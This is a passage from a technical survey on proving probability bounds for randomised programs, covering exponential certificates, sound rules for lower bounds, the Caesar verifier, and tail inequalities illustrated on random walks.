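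This second algorithm is complete for affine programs, in which every update and condition is linear. If an exponential certificate with a linear exponent exists, the algorithm finds one close to optimal. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of variables, but Wang, Sun and colleagues report that this rarely happens in practice. The algorithm also requires a formula for the average of an exponential of each random draw. For example, if r is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average of e^(γr) is (e^γ − 1)/γ.

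On the race, the two algorithms gave very different bounds:

| Tortoise starts at | Hoeffding's lemma | Convex programming | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 6.84 × 10⁻³ | 2.16 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 40 | 9.08 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 45 | 6.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.65 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Most of the gap comes from how the program is encoded. The model has two steps per round, one for the loop test and one for the coin flip, and the first algorithm requires η to fall by the same ε in both. Treating a whole round as one step roughly doubles ε, and Hoeffding's lemma then gives 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for a start at 40. This is small enough to certify a threshold of one in a million, which the first version of the bound can't do for the same race.

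### Comparison with earlier methods

Wang, Sun and colleagues compared their upper bounds with published ones for eight other programs. These rows cover six of them:

| Program and event | Earlier bound | Hoeffding's lemma | Convex programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised adder ends at least 25 above its mean | 0.080 | 0.0754 | 0.0743 |
| Robot ends at least 1.8 from its mean position | 2.04 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.166 | 9.64 × 10⁻⁶ |
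| Collecting five coupons takes more than 100 steps | 0.006 | 0.102 | 7.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Random walk takes more than 500 steps | 1.40 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.43 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.57 × 10⁻¹² |
| One-dimensional walk from 10 exceeds 1,000 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.73 × 10⁻⁶⁴ | 7.82 × 10⁻²⁰⁸ |
| Three-dimensional walk from (100, 100, 100) exceeds a total of 1,000 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4.83 × 10⁻²⁸¹ | 10⁻³²³⁰ |

Convex programming gave the best bound on every benchmark and never took longer than 1.72 seconds. The algorithm based on Hoeffding's lemma took between 41 and 127 seconds, although it is the one with the polynomial-time guarantee. Its bounds were sometimes worse than the earlier ones, for example on the robot and coupon benchmarks. Questions about running time are handled by adding a step counter to the program and asserting that the count stays below a limit.

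An exponential certificate gives a nearly exact bound for the one-dimensional walk. In each round, x falls by 2 or rises by 1 with equal probability, and the walk ends when x drops below 0. The expected value of f(x) = uˣ⁻¹⁰⁰¹ stays the same from one round to the next if u⁻² + u = 2, and the solution above 1 is the golden ratio, about 1.618. From x = 10, this gives the bound in the table, 1.618⁻⁹⁹¹. The true probability is less than 1% smaller, because f is almost 0 wherever the walk ends safely and exactly 1 at x = 1,001, the only value where the assertion can first fail.

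The fit is much worse for the five-coupon problem from Diabolo's benchmarks. The true probability of needing more than 100 steps is about 10⁻⁹, and even the best exponential bound is tens of thousands of times too high. The exponent has to fall by the same amount for every coupon, even though the first new coupon comes at once and the last takes five steps on average. The algorithm is complete only in the sense that no certificate of this shape does noticeably better.

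Sometimes the certificate's shape rules out any useful bound. Suppose a walk starts at 1, moves up or down by 1 with equal probability, stops safely at 0 and fails at 1,000. An exponential e^(ax) rises on average unless a = 0, so the best exponential certificate is the constant 1. The linear function f(x) = x/1000 meets all three conditions and gives the exact probability, 0.001.

The smallest numbers in the table are not necessarily the best possible bounds. For the three-dimensional walk, the table gives 10⁻³²³⁰, but the function printed in the paper's appendix gives about 10⁻²⁸⁰³ at this starting point. A check of the conditions by hand shows that exp(13.8 × (x + y + z − 1000)) is also a certificate, with a bound of about 10⁻⁴¹⁹⁵, so all three numbers are valid upper bounds. The differences don't matter in practice, because the chance that a model of a real system is wrong is far greater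 than any of these numbers.

### Continuous draws

When a loop draws continuous values, the expected value in the third condition is an integral. This integral may have no closed form, or its closed form may involve numbers such as π that are awkward for an automatic solver. *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs* (Batz, Katoen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the integral with an upper Riemann sum, much like GuBPI's upper bounds, using N equal pieces for each draw.

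Their introductory example estimates π/4 by throwing M random points into a square of side 1 and counting those inside a quarter circle of radius 1. Each point adds π/4 ≈ 0.785 to the count on average. With N = 16, the grid has 256 small squares, of which 214 contain at least one point of the quarter circle, so the upper sum is 214/256 ≈ 0.836. If i is the number of the current throw, an invariant for the loop is

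$$\text{count} + 0.85 \times (M - i + 1).$$

Each throw increases the first term by at most 0.836 on average and decreases the second by 0.85. The invariant therefore doesn't increase on average, and the expected final count is at most 0.85M for every M.

Replacing each continuous draw with N equally likely points would not guarantee a bound, because the result could be above or below the true integral. In the extreme case where each draw is replaced with its mean, every throw lands at (½, ½), inside the quarter circle, and the expected count is M.

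The largest value on a piece is at most some number exactly when every value on the piece is, so an SMT solver can check a statement about all points of the piece without computing the maximum. Batz and colleagues prove that the sums converge to the exact integrals under mild assumptions. They also show that, for a fairly general class of programs, a search can eventually expose any false upper bound, but no algorithm can confirm every true one.

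In a long loop, small errors in the sum multiply. Suppose the hare's move is a uniform draw between 0 and 2, and the race runs until one of the animals reaches 100. With exact integrals and b = 3.25, an exponential certificate bounds the hare's chance of winning by 2.5 × 10⁻²³. An upper sum with 16 pieces makes the average of e^(by) after one move 22% too large. The certificate has to allow for this factor in each of 59 rounds, which raises the bound about 107,000-fold, to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. With 1,000 pieces, the bound rises by only 21% in total.

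### Checking certificates with Caesar

Batz and colleagues built their method into Caesar, an open-source verifier. *Caesar* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool after five years of development. The user writes the program, the bound to prove and an invariant for each loop. Caesar turns the conditions on the invariant into logical formulas and passes them to the solver Z3, which proves them, finds a counterexample or fails to do either.

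One of their examples is a protocol that sends a number of packets over a channel that loses 1% of transmissions. It tries each packet up to a maximum number of times and aborts if all the tries fail. The bound to prove is

$$P(\text{abort}) \;\le\; 1 - \bigl(1 - 0.01^{\,\text{tries}}\bigr)^{\text{packets}} .$$

For 1,000 packets and three tries, this is about 0.001, and a fourth try reduces it to about 0.00001. A proof of the formula covers every number of packets and tries, whereas a tool that enumerates states has to analyse each combination separately.

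A true bound can fail the check. Schröer and colleagues show this with the coin-flip counter from the previous section, which adds 1 for each head and stops at the first tail. If the count is now c, the expected final count is c + 1 while the loop is running and c once it has stopped, so c + 1 is an upper bound in both cases. But after one more round, the bound becomes c + 2 if the coin lands heads and stays at c + 1 if it lands tails. The average, c + 1.5, is greater than c + 1, so Caesar reports that the invariant might not be inductive. The more precise invariant, "c + 1 if the loop is running and c if it has stopped", passes.

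To show that an upper bound is false, Caesar needs a lower bound that exceeds it, for example from unrolling the loop. It warns users when they combine rules in a way that would make a proof or a refutation unsound, such as using Park induction to prove a lower bound on a least fixed point.

### Certificates from neural networks and language models

Caesar checks the invariant but leaves the user to find it. Because the check is separate from the search, the search can use untrusted methods. A bad guess wastes time, but it can't produce a false bound unless the checker is also wrong.

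Neural networks are one source of guesses. A typical procedure trains a network on sample states until it seems to meet the conditions, and a verifier then looks for a state where it doesn't. Any such state is added to the training data, and the cycle repeats until the verifier proves that none exists. Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026) apply neural networks to quantitative verification. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2025) verify control policies with "logarithmic neural certificates". Logarithms help because a certificate's values can span an enormous range. In the race, f runs from 10⁻⁷ or less up to 44,000, but the natural logarithms of those two numbers are only about −16 and 11. The verifier still has to check the third condition over whole regions of states, which is harder for a network than for a single exponential.

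Language models have been tried mostly on ordinary loops, where an invariant is a statement that stays true from round to round. In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025), models given step-by-step guidance produced invariants that passed verification in up to 49% of cases. *Quokka* (2025), which also has a verifier check a model's suggestions, distinguishes invariants that are merely correct from those strong enough to help prove the final assertion. For a probabilistic loop, the constant 1 is a correct but useless suggestion, and the value of f at the start measures a certificate's strength. Schröer and colleagues plan to extend Caesar with language models that discover invariants.

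## Proving lower bounds on loops, and why one inductive step is not enough

The certificates in the previous section give only upper bounds on a probability. Lower bounds show how loose those upper bounds could be, and they can prove that a randomised algorithm succeeds often enough. Unrolling a loop gives a lower bound automatically, because runs that have already ended in the event count towards its probability whatever the other runs do. Lower bounds are harder to prove than upper bounds when an analyst instead guesses a bounding function and checks it against one iteration of the loop. By Park induction, passing this check proves an upper bound for any loop, but the same check with the inequality reversed can accept a false lower bound.

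### Where the reversed check goes wrong

Let Φ(g) again be the right-hand side of the loop equation, with a function g in place of the true value V. Unrolling computes Φ(0), Φ(Φ(0)) and so on, all of which are lower bounds on V. Zaiser and colleagues prove that the lower bounds from unrolling converge to the true distribution for every program in their discrete language, even one that may run forever.

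Park induction proves that a guess g is an upper bound on V, the smallest solution of the loop equation, if Φ(g) ≤ g. If instead g ≤ Φ(g), applying Φ repeatedly raises the values from g to a solution, but that solution may be larger than V, so g may be too large to be a lower bound. Hark and colleagues call a guess with g ≤ Φ(g) a subinvariant, and they call the unsound rule that accepts every subinvariant as a lower bound simple lower induction.

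A random walk that drifts away from its goal shows the problem:

```
x = 1
while x > 0:
    if flip(1/3):
        x = x - 1
    else:
        x = x + 1
```

From position x, the walk reaches 0 with probability 2⁻ˣ, so the true value at the start is 1/2. But the constant function 1 passes the reversed check, since an average of ones is 1. Simple lower induction would conclude that the walk always reaches 0. In fact, for every A between 0 and 1, the function

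$$V_A(x) = 2^{-x} + A\,(1 - 2^{-x})$$

solves the loop equation. The number A is the value credited to runs that never stop. The true solution has A = 0, and the constant 1 has A = 1. Checking one round cannot settle A, because no single round reveals whether a run will ever stop.

The reversed check can also fail on a loop that stops with probability 1:

```
a = 1
b = 0
while a != 0:
    if flip(1/2):
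        a = 0
    else:
        b = b + 1
```

This is the coin-flip counter with a flag, and the query is the mean of b at the end. While the loop is running, that mean is b + 1. Now guess b + 1 + 2ᵇ for a running loop and b for a stopped one. The average after one round is

$$\tfrac12\, b + \tfrac12\,\bigl(b + 2 + 2^{b+1}\bigr) = b + 1 + 2^b .$$

The guess passes with equality. At b = 0 it gives 2, but the true mean is 1. (Hark and colleagues' own version of this counterexample counts the rounds in a separate variable k and uses 2ᵏ, with the same effect.)

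### The value left on unfinished runs

Applying the guess after some unrolling shows what a sound rule needs. Suppose g passes the reversed check, and follow the loop for n rounds. Let Lₙ be the contribution of the runs that have stopped by then. Let Rₙ be the contribution of the runs still going, each valued at g of its current state. The average of g never falls from one round to the next, so

$$g(\text{start}) \;\le\; L_n + R_n .$$

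Lₙ is the lower bound from unrolling and never exceeds V(start). If Rₙ shrinks to 0, g(start) is therefore a valid lower bound. For the two false guesses it does not:

| Rounds | Walk, guess 1: Lₙ | Walk, guess 1: Rₙ | Counter, guess b + 1 + 2ᵇ: Lₙ | Counter, guess b + 1 + 2ᵇ: Rₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.407 | 0.593 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.470 | 0.530 | 0.989 | 1.011 |
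| Limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Half of the walk's runs never stop, and the guess assigns 1 to each of them. In the counter, the runs still going after n rounds have probability only 2⁻ⁿ, but the guess grows like 2ⁿ on them, so they always contribute at least 1. With the correct guess b + 1, Rₙ is (n + 1)/2ⁿ, which shrinks to 0.

Hark and colleagues express this requirement through uniform integrability, a notion from probability theory. They call g uniformly integrable if applying Φ to it repeatedly converges to V, and they show that a subinvariant is a lower bound exactly when it has this property. For a loop that stops with probability 1, the property means that the limit of the averages equals the average of the limit. Under the usual definition, the part of the average that comes from values above a cut-off must become small as the cut-off rises, for all rounds at once. The guess b +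 1 + 2ᵇ violates this because, however high the cut-off, values above it still contribute more than 1 to the average in some later round.

### Conditions that an analyst can check

Testing uniform integrability directly is about as hard as finding V. Hark and colleagues therefore adapt the optional stopping theorem. The theorem concerns a quantity whose average never falls from one round to the next, and it gives conditions under which the average at the random moment of stopping is also no lower than the starting value. Any one of these combinations is enough, provided that g passes the reversed check, g is finite and the loop's body always finishes with probability 1:

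| Condition on the loop | Condition on the guess g |
|---|---|
| From each starting state, the number of rounds has a fixed limit | g remains finite when one applies Φ any number of times |
| The expected number of rounds is finite from every state | g equals the final value where the loop has stopped, Φ(g) is finite, and the average size of g's change in one round is at most a constant c in every state |
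| The loop stops with probability 1 | g and the final value both stay below a constant c |

If the number of rounds has a limit, every run has finished by then, so Rₙ is 0 once n reaches that limit. If g stays below a constant c, Rₙ is at most c times the probability that the loop is still running after n rounds. This probability shrinks to 0 as n grows if the loop stops with probability 1.

The middle row needs a slightly longer argument. At any time, g is at most its starting value plus the sizes of all its changes until the loop stops. The mean of this total is at most g(start) + c × (expected number of rounds), which is finite. When a quantity has a finite mean, an event's contribution to that mean shrinks to 0 as the event's probability does, so Rₙ also shrinks to 0.

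The walk fails the conditions in all three rows because half its runs never stop. Its guess, the constant 1, is bounded, so a bounded guess alone is not enough. The counter stops after two rounds on average, but the guess b + 1 + 2ᵇ has no upper limit and changes by 1 + 2ᵇ in each round, so no constant c bounds the change in every state. The guess b + 1 changes by exactly 1, so it meets the conditions in the middle row and is a lower bound. It also passes the check for upper bounds, so b + 1 is the exact mean.

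The last row is usually the most convenient for probabilities, where g lies between 0 and 1. In the previous section, x/1000 bounded from above the chance that a fair walk from 1 hits 1,000 before 0. That walk stops with probability 1, and x/1000 passes the reversed check with equality, so 0.001 is also a certified lower bound.

An earlier rule by Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan for bounded functions also covers loops that may run forever. It accepts a subinvariant g if, for some ε above 0, the function ε · g is at most the probability of stopping in every state. The rule works because Rₙ is then at most 1/ε times the probability that a run stops after round n, which shrinks to 0. No ε works for the constant 1 on the drifting walk, because the probability of stopping, 2⁻ˣ, gets arbitrarily small. To apply the rule to the correct guess 2⁻ˣ, the analyst must already know that the probability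 of stopping is at least some fixed fraction of 2⁻ˣ, which is close to what the proof is meant to establish.

### Finding lower bounds with Jensen's inequality

These rules check a guess but don't produce one. Wang and colleagues, whose exponential certificates bounded the hare's chances from above, also developed the first automatic algorithm for lower bounds on the probability of violating an assertion. It looks for an exponential function exp(η), where η is linear in the program's variables. Jensen's inequality states that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average:

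$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{X}\bigr] \;\ge\; e^{\,\mathbb{E}[X]} .$$

The reversed check requires a lower bound on the average of exp(η) after one round. By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of the average of η is such a bound. Taking logarithms then leaves linear inequalities, which are much easier to solve.

Wang and colleagues give computation on unreliable hardware as one use. For example, suppose a machine has x tasks left. In each round, the hardware fails with probability p, which ends the run. Otherwise, the machine completes a task with probability 3/4 or creates a new one with probability 1/4. What is the probability that it finishes all the tasks?

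Guess g(x) = e⁻ᵃˣ, and 0 after a failure. If the hardware works, x falls by 1/2 on average, so by Jensen's inequality the reversed check holds whenever

$$e^{-ax} \;\le\; (1-p)\,e^{-a(x - 1/2)} .$$

The variable x cancels, and the smallest suitable a is −2 ln(1 − p). Starting from ten tasks, the bound is (1 − p)²⁰, where 20 is the expected number of rounds on perfect hardware. The bound is valid because the loop stops with probability 1 and g never exceeds 1.

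The bound's accuracy depends on p. For p = 10⁻⁷ the bound is 0.999998, which is correct to all the digits shown. For p = 0.1 it is 0.122, while the exact value is 0.155. For p = 0.5 it is about 10⁻⁶, almost a hundred times too low. Jensen's inequality replaces the random number of rounds with its average, so it doesn't account for the unusually short runs that produce most of the successes when failures are common.

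The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it may fail to find an exponential lower bound even when one exists. It also requires the program to have linear updates and conditions and to stop with probability 1, so it can't be used on the drifting walk.

### Loops that may never stop

A simple way to deal with such a loop is to put up a barrier. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Possibly Divergent Probabilistic Programs*, strengthen the loop's condition so that the loop stops earlier, and they count a run only if it would have stopped under the original condition too. For the drifting walk, they replace "x > 0" with "0 < x < M". Runs that reach M now count as 0, although some of them would have come back. The modified walk stops with probability 1, so the rule for bounded functions applies to it, and the guess 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ᴹ passes the reversed check. Hence

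$$P(\text{reach } 0 \text{ from } x) \;\ge\; 2^{-x} - 2^{-M} .$$

With a barrier at 20, the lower bound from position 1 is 0.499999. Feng and colleagues show that the barrier reduces the bound by at most the probability of hitting it times the largest true value beyond it. From beyond a barrier at M, the walk returns to 0 with probability at most 2⁻ᴹ, so the reduction approaches 0 as M grows.

If the barrier leaves only finitely many states, the value of the modified loop can be found by solving a system of linear equations, so no guess is needed. Feng and colleagues did this for a random walk on a three-dimensional grid, where each step goes to one of the six neighbouring points. Earlier mathematicians had shown that a walk starting next to the origin reaches the origin with probability 0.3405. The model checker PRISM computed lower bounds for walks confined to cubes, and the bounds rose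 towards this number as the cubes grew.

Another example is Zeroconf, a protocol by which a device picks its own network address. In the model, an address is already in use with probability 0.5. The device sends up to N probes to find out, and each probe or its reply gets lost with probability 0.001. If every probe fails, the device wrongly keeps the address. The goal was to prove that the device gets an unused address with probability at least 0.99999999999. The tool cegispro2, which searches for subinvariants automatically, found none within 20 minutes. With the extra condition N ≤ 10, it found one in less than a second. The proof then doesn't cover larger N, because the strengthened loop stops immediately for those values and counts as 0.

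A barrier can prove that a mean is infinite. The section on discrete programs described a variable that starts at 1 and doubles with each head. Stopping the loop once this variable reaches 2ᵐ gives a lower bound of m/2 on its mean, which grows without limit as m grows.

The approach fails if a run can get stuck inside the loop's body. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, each round sets x equal to y, swaps x and y, or enters an endless inner loop, with probability 1/3 each. The outer loop stops when x = y, so if x and y differ at the start, it stops with probability 1/2. Any condition that allows at least one round leaves at least a 1/3 chance that the run never stops, and a condition that allows no rounds gives the useless bound 0.

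Other rules require a set of states that the program leaves with probability at most p and inside which it stops with probability 1. The program then stops with probability at least 1 − p. On the drifting walk, no single set of this kind proves the exact value of 1/2, because some runs leave any finite range of positions and still return. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2024) repairs an earlier completeness claim by requiring a set for every n that the program leaves with probability at most p + 1/n. Each set proves a lower bound of 1 − p − 1/n, slightly below the target of 1 − p.

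### An exact bound in one proof

Kura, Unno and Tsukada (2025), in *Supermartingales for Unique Fixed Points*, prove the exact value for the drifting walk without a barrier or a limit. Besides the guess g, their rule uses a known upper bound u and a helper function r, both finite and nonnegative. The conditions are:

1. Φ(u) ≤ u, so u is an upper bound by Park induction.
2. g ≤ u and g ≤ Φ(g).
3. In every running state, r falls by at least u on average in the next round, and in every stopped state r is at least u.

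The third condition ensures that Rₙ, the part due to unfinished runs, shrinks to 0. Under this condition, the average of u on the runs still going, summed over all rounds, is at most r(start). Since r(start) is finite, the terms of the sum must shrink to 0, and because g is at most u, Rₙ does too. If u is the constant 1, then r bounds the expected number of rounds, and the condition is the standard way to prove that a loop stops. A smaller u makes the condition weaker.

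For the walk, take u(x) = g(x) = 2⁻ˣ, with r(0) = 1 and

$$r(x) = 18\,\bigl(\tfrac23\bigr)^{x} \quad \text{for } x \ge 1 .$$

From x = 2 upwards, the average of r after one round is 17 × (2/3)ˣ, a drop of (2/3)ˣ, which is more than 2⁻ˣ. From x = 1, r falls from 12 to an average of about 5.67, a drop that also exceeds 2⁻ˣ. The probability of reaching 0 is therefore exactly 2⁻ˣ. Runs that never reach 0 don't invalidate the bound because they drift to positions where u is almost 0. The false guess 1 fails because u would have to be at least 1, and a finite r would then imply that the walk stops after a finite expected number of rounds, which it does not.

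Kura and colleagues handle loops that get stuck inside their bodies by first replacing Φ with something smaller. In the swapping example, they give the endless branch a weight of 0, which can only lower the answer, and then prove the exact value of 1/2. The rule also covers expected running times, their higher moments and programs with conditioning.

The method can't always prove the exact value in one proof. A fair walk from 1 reaches 0 with probability 1, but the expected number of steps is infinite, so no suitable r exists. Kura and colleagues get as close to the exact value as they like by multiplying the value by a factor slightly below 1 in each round. With a factor of 0.9999, the lower bound for the fair walk is 0.986, and with 0.999999 it is 0.9986. Their software searches for polynomials and doesn't yet handle exponential functions, so it can't find the exact proof for the drifting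 walk by itself.

### What an algorithm can confirm

Benjamin Kaminski and Joost-Pieter Katoen showed in 2015 that lower bounds are easier than upper bounds in the sense of computability theory. Checking whether V is greater than a rational number q is semi-decidable, which means an algorithm can confirm the claim if it is true but may run forever if it is false. The algorithm confirms a true claim by unrolling the program until the lower bound exceeds q.

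Upper bounds have no such procedure. If a program runs an ordinary computation and reports harm when the computation ends, the probability of harm is either 1 or 0, and confirming that this probability is below 1/2 means confirming that the computation never ends. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every computation. Kaminski and Katoen found that the general problem is harder still. The claim "V is less than q" means that, for some gap δ above 0, the lower bounds from unrolling stay below q − δ forever. Even with a device that could tell whether any ordinary computation ends, this claim would only be semi-decidable.

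Although upper bounds are easier than lower bounds to prove by induction, they are harder to prove algorithmically. Park induction makes an upper bound easy to check once a suitable function is known, but no algorithm can always find that function and verify its inequality in every reachable state. A strict lower bound needs no such function, because unrolling the loop a finite number of times is enough to prove it.

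Kaminski and Katoen also showed that deciding whether a program stops with probability 1 is not even semi-decidable. Once an analyst has proved by other means that a particular program does stop with probability 1, an upper bound on an event's probability is 1 minus a lower bound on the probability of its complement. Unrolling therefore eventually confirms every true strict bound, upper or lower.

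## Bounding averages, moments and tails

To bound a tail probability, such as the chance that a program runs far too long, an analyst can first bound an average, for example the mean running time, and then apply an inequality from probability theory. The example in this section is a random walk that tends upwards:

```
x = 0
steps = 0
while x < 100:
    if flip(3/4):
        x = x + 1
    else:
        x = x - 1
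    steps = steps + 1
```

Let T be the number of steps in the walk. The reflection principle, a standard way of counting the paths that hit a barrier, gives the exact probability that T > 500, which is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. We can measure how far each inequality's bound is from this value.

### Markov's inequality

Let d = 100 − x be the remaining distance. The mean number of remaining steps is 2d. Each step adds 1 to the count and reduces d by 1/2 on average, and 1 + 2(d − 1/2) = 2d, so 2d is an upper bound on the mean by Park induction. The optional stopping conditions from the previous section make it a lower bound too. From x = 0, the mean is 200 steps.

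Runs of 500 steps or more contribute at least 500 × P(T ≥ 500) to this mean, and the other runs can't contribute a negative amount. Hence

$$P(T \ge 500) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[T]}{500} = \frac{200}{500} = 0.4 .$$

This is Markov's inequality, which needs only a nonnegative quantity and an upper bound on its mean. The mean alone cannot give a tighter bound, since a program that takes 500 steps with probability 0.4 and otherwise stops immediately also has a mean of 200.

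The same argument works for any nonnegative function φ that never decreases:

$$P(T \ge t) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[\varphi(T)]}{\varphi(t)} .$$

All the other bounds in this section apply this inequality to a different function or quantity. Taking φ(T) = T² requires the second moment, E[T²]. If T′ is the number of steps left after the next one, then (1 + T′)² = 1 + 2T′ + T′², so computing the second moment also requires the mean. The solution is 4d² + 6d, which is 40,600 at the start, and the bound falls to 40,600/500² = 0.162.

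Kura, Urabe and Hasuo automated this calculation in *Tail Probabilities for Randomized Program Runtimes via Martingales for Higher Moments* (2018) by searching for bounds on several moments at once. One of their programs collects four different coupons. Markov's inequality, with an upper bound of 68 on the mean, gives a probability of at most 0.680 that the program reaches a deadline of 100 steps. Using the fifth moment lowers this bound to 0.105. Higher moments help more as the deadline gets later, because the k-th moment is divided by the k-th power of the deadline.

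### Variance and the lower bound on the mean

The second moment of T is large mainly because T is usually near 200. The variance, E[T²] − E[T]², measures only the spread around the mean. For the walk it is 40,600 − 40,000 = 600. To use it, add a number s ≥ 0 to the deviation from the mean before squaring:

$$P(T - 200 \ge 300) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[(T - 200 + s)^2]}{(300 + s)^2} \;=\; \frac{600 + s^2}{(300+s)^2} .$$

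The best choice is s = 2, which gives about 0.0066. In general, for a variance V and a deviation a, the best s turns the right-hand side into V/(V + a²), which gives Cantelli's inequality. This bound is also the best possible from the mean and variance alone, because a program that takes 500 steps with probability 0.0066 and 198 steps otherwise has almost exactly the same mean and variance as the walk.

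The variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean, so an upper bound on the variance requires a lower bound on the mean. Suppose an analysis proves that the second moment is exactly 40,600, but only that the mean lies between 190 and 200. The variance could then be as high as 40,600 − 190² = 4,500, and Cantelli's bound rises to 0.048. A 5% error in the lower bound on the mean makes the tail bound seven times larger. Without any positive lower bound on the mean, Cantelli's bound is 0.31, which is worse than the 0.162 obtained directly from the second moment.

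Wang, Hoffmann and Reps (2020), in *Central Moment Analysis for Cost Accumulators in Probabilistic Programs*, therefore compute upper and lower bounds on the moments together. Their example is a walk over a distance d whose steps are uniform between −1 and 2. The tool proves that the mean number of steps lies between 2d and 2d + 4 and that the second moment is at most 4d² + 22d + 28. Subtracting (2d)² leaves a variance of at most 22d + 28. For d = 100, the three inequalities bound the probability of taking 400 steps or more by 0.51, 0.264 and 0.055:

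| Inequality | Bound for d = 100 | Limit for large d |
|---|---|---|
| Markov, from the mean | 0.51 | 1/2 |
| Markov, from the second moment | 0.264 | 1/4 |
| Cantelli, from the variance | 0.055 | 0 |

The fourth power of the deviation from the mean can give an even tighter bound. For the walk from 0 to 100, its average is 1,195,800, and dividing by 300⁴ bounds the probability of a deviation of at least 300 by 0.00015. An upper bound on this average requires lower bounds on the first and third moments.

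### Using the individual steps

Moments summarise the running time in a few numbers, but the program also gives the distribution of every step. A walk that takes more than 500 steps must still be below 100 after step 500. If we let the walk continue past 100, its position after step 500 is the sum of 500 independent steps, and this sum has mean 250. The walk can therefore take more than 500 steps only if the sum is at least 150 below its mean.

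An exponential function suits sums, since the exponential of a sum is a product, and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. If X is one step, then for any t ≥ 0,

$$P(x_{500} \le 100) \;\le\; e^{100t}\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[e^{-tX}]\bigr)^{500} .$$

Hoeffding's lemma, which gave one kind of exponential certificate earlier, bounds the average in brackets using only the mean of a step, 1/2, and the width of its range, 2. The right-hand side becomes exp(−150t + 250t²), which is smallest at t = 0.3, where it equals e^(−22.5), or 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. This bound, known as Hoeffding's inequality, is about 40 million times smaller than Cantelli's because it requires independent steps of limited size. A long delay then takes many unlucky steps, which rules out programs like the one that takes either 198 or 500 steps.

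Hoeffding's lemma has to cover every distribution with the same mean and range. Chernoff's method uses the actual average instead, which for this walk is

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{-tX}] = \tfrac34 e^{-t} + \tfrac14 e^{t} .$$

The position after an even number of steps is even, so a walk still below 100 at step 500 is at 98 or lower. Replacing 100 by 98 and taking t ≈ 0.35 gives a bound of 8.8 × 10⁻¹³. Hoeffding's bound with 98 is 9.2 × 10⁻¹¹, so most of the improvement comes from using the exact distribution of a step. The new bound is still 20 times the true value. Only a factor of 1.4 of this gap comes from walks that reach 100 in time and fall back below it by step 500.

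| Inequality | Information used | Bound on P(T > 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Markov | Mean of T | 0.4 |
| Markov on T² | Second moment of T | 0.162 |
| Cantelli | Mean and variance of T | 0.0066 |
| Chebyshev, fourth power | Mean and fourth central moment of T | 0.00015 |
| Hoeffding | Independent steps, their mean and range | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Chernoff | Independent steps, their exact distribution | 8.8 × 10⁻¹³ |
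| Exact | All of the above | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Chernoff's method also works on the running time directly, with φ(T) = rᵀ for some r above 1. For the probability of taking at least 501 steps, the best r is about 1.131 and the bound is 1.57 × 10⁻¹², the same as the bound from the exponential certificate in the earlier table of benchmarks. *Concentration-Bound Analysis for Probabilistic Programs and Probabilistic Recurrence Relations* (2020) gives other algorithms that search for exponential supermartingales.

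The best moment bound is always at least as good as the best exponential bound, because rᵀ is a sum of powers of T with positive coefficients. For this walk, however, the best moment is around the 60th, and Kura and colleagues went no further than the fifth in their experiments.

### Steps that depend on the past

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent draws, but in many programs a step's distribution depends on earlier steps. The survey *Quantitative Analysis of Programs with Probabilities and Concentration of Measure Inequalities* lists this as one reason why the standard inequalities often can't be used on programs directly. The other reasons are that these inequalities require bounded draws and cover only sums.

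The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality relaxes the first requirement. It applies to a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value. If the martingale M changes by at most c in each step, then

$$P(M_n - M_0 \ge t) \;\le\; \exp\Bigl(-\frac{t^2}{2nc^2}\Bigr),$$

and the same bound holds for a fall of t or more. The upward bound needs only a supermartingale. Valiant and Wootters (2026), in *Martingales, the Doob Martingale, and Azuma-Hoeffding Tail Bounds*, present it as a Chernoff-style bound for sums of certain dependent variables.

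If we again let the walk continue past 100, x − n/2 is a martingale, where n is the number of steps. Its changes are +1/2 and −3/2, so c is 1.5, and Azuma's inequality gives e^(−10), or 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. This is much weaker than Hoeffding's 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ because it allows changes anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5, a range of width 3, while the actual range has width 2. A version of Azuma's inequality that uses the width gives exactly Hoeffding's bound, so an analyst should record the range of the changes and not just their largest size.

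*Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales* (Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan, 2013) applies the inequality to a program that adds 500 uniform draws from [0, 1]. If x is the sum after i draws, 2x − i is a martingale that changes by at most 1 per draw. The paper concludes that the final sum lies between 200 and 300 with probability at least 0.84. This is true, but the calculation uses t = 50, which proves the same probability for the narrower range from 225 to 275. For the range from 200 to 300, t is 100 and the failure probability is at most 2e^(−10), about 0.00009, so the same theorem gives a probability of at least 0.9999.

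### How tools find the ingredients

The mean, the moments and the martingales in these examples all come from solving equations, which a computer can do. A typical tool starts with a template, a formula with unknown coefficients. For the walk's mean, take the template ad + b. The condition for an upper bound is

$$1 + a\bigl(d - \tfrac12\bigr) + b \;\le\; ad + b ,$$

which simplifies to a ≥ 2. The smallest solution that stays nonnegative while the loop runs and when it stops is 2d. For a martingale, take c₁x + c₂n. One step changes it by c₁/2 + c₂ on average, and setting this to zero gives x − n/2, up to a constant factor.

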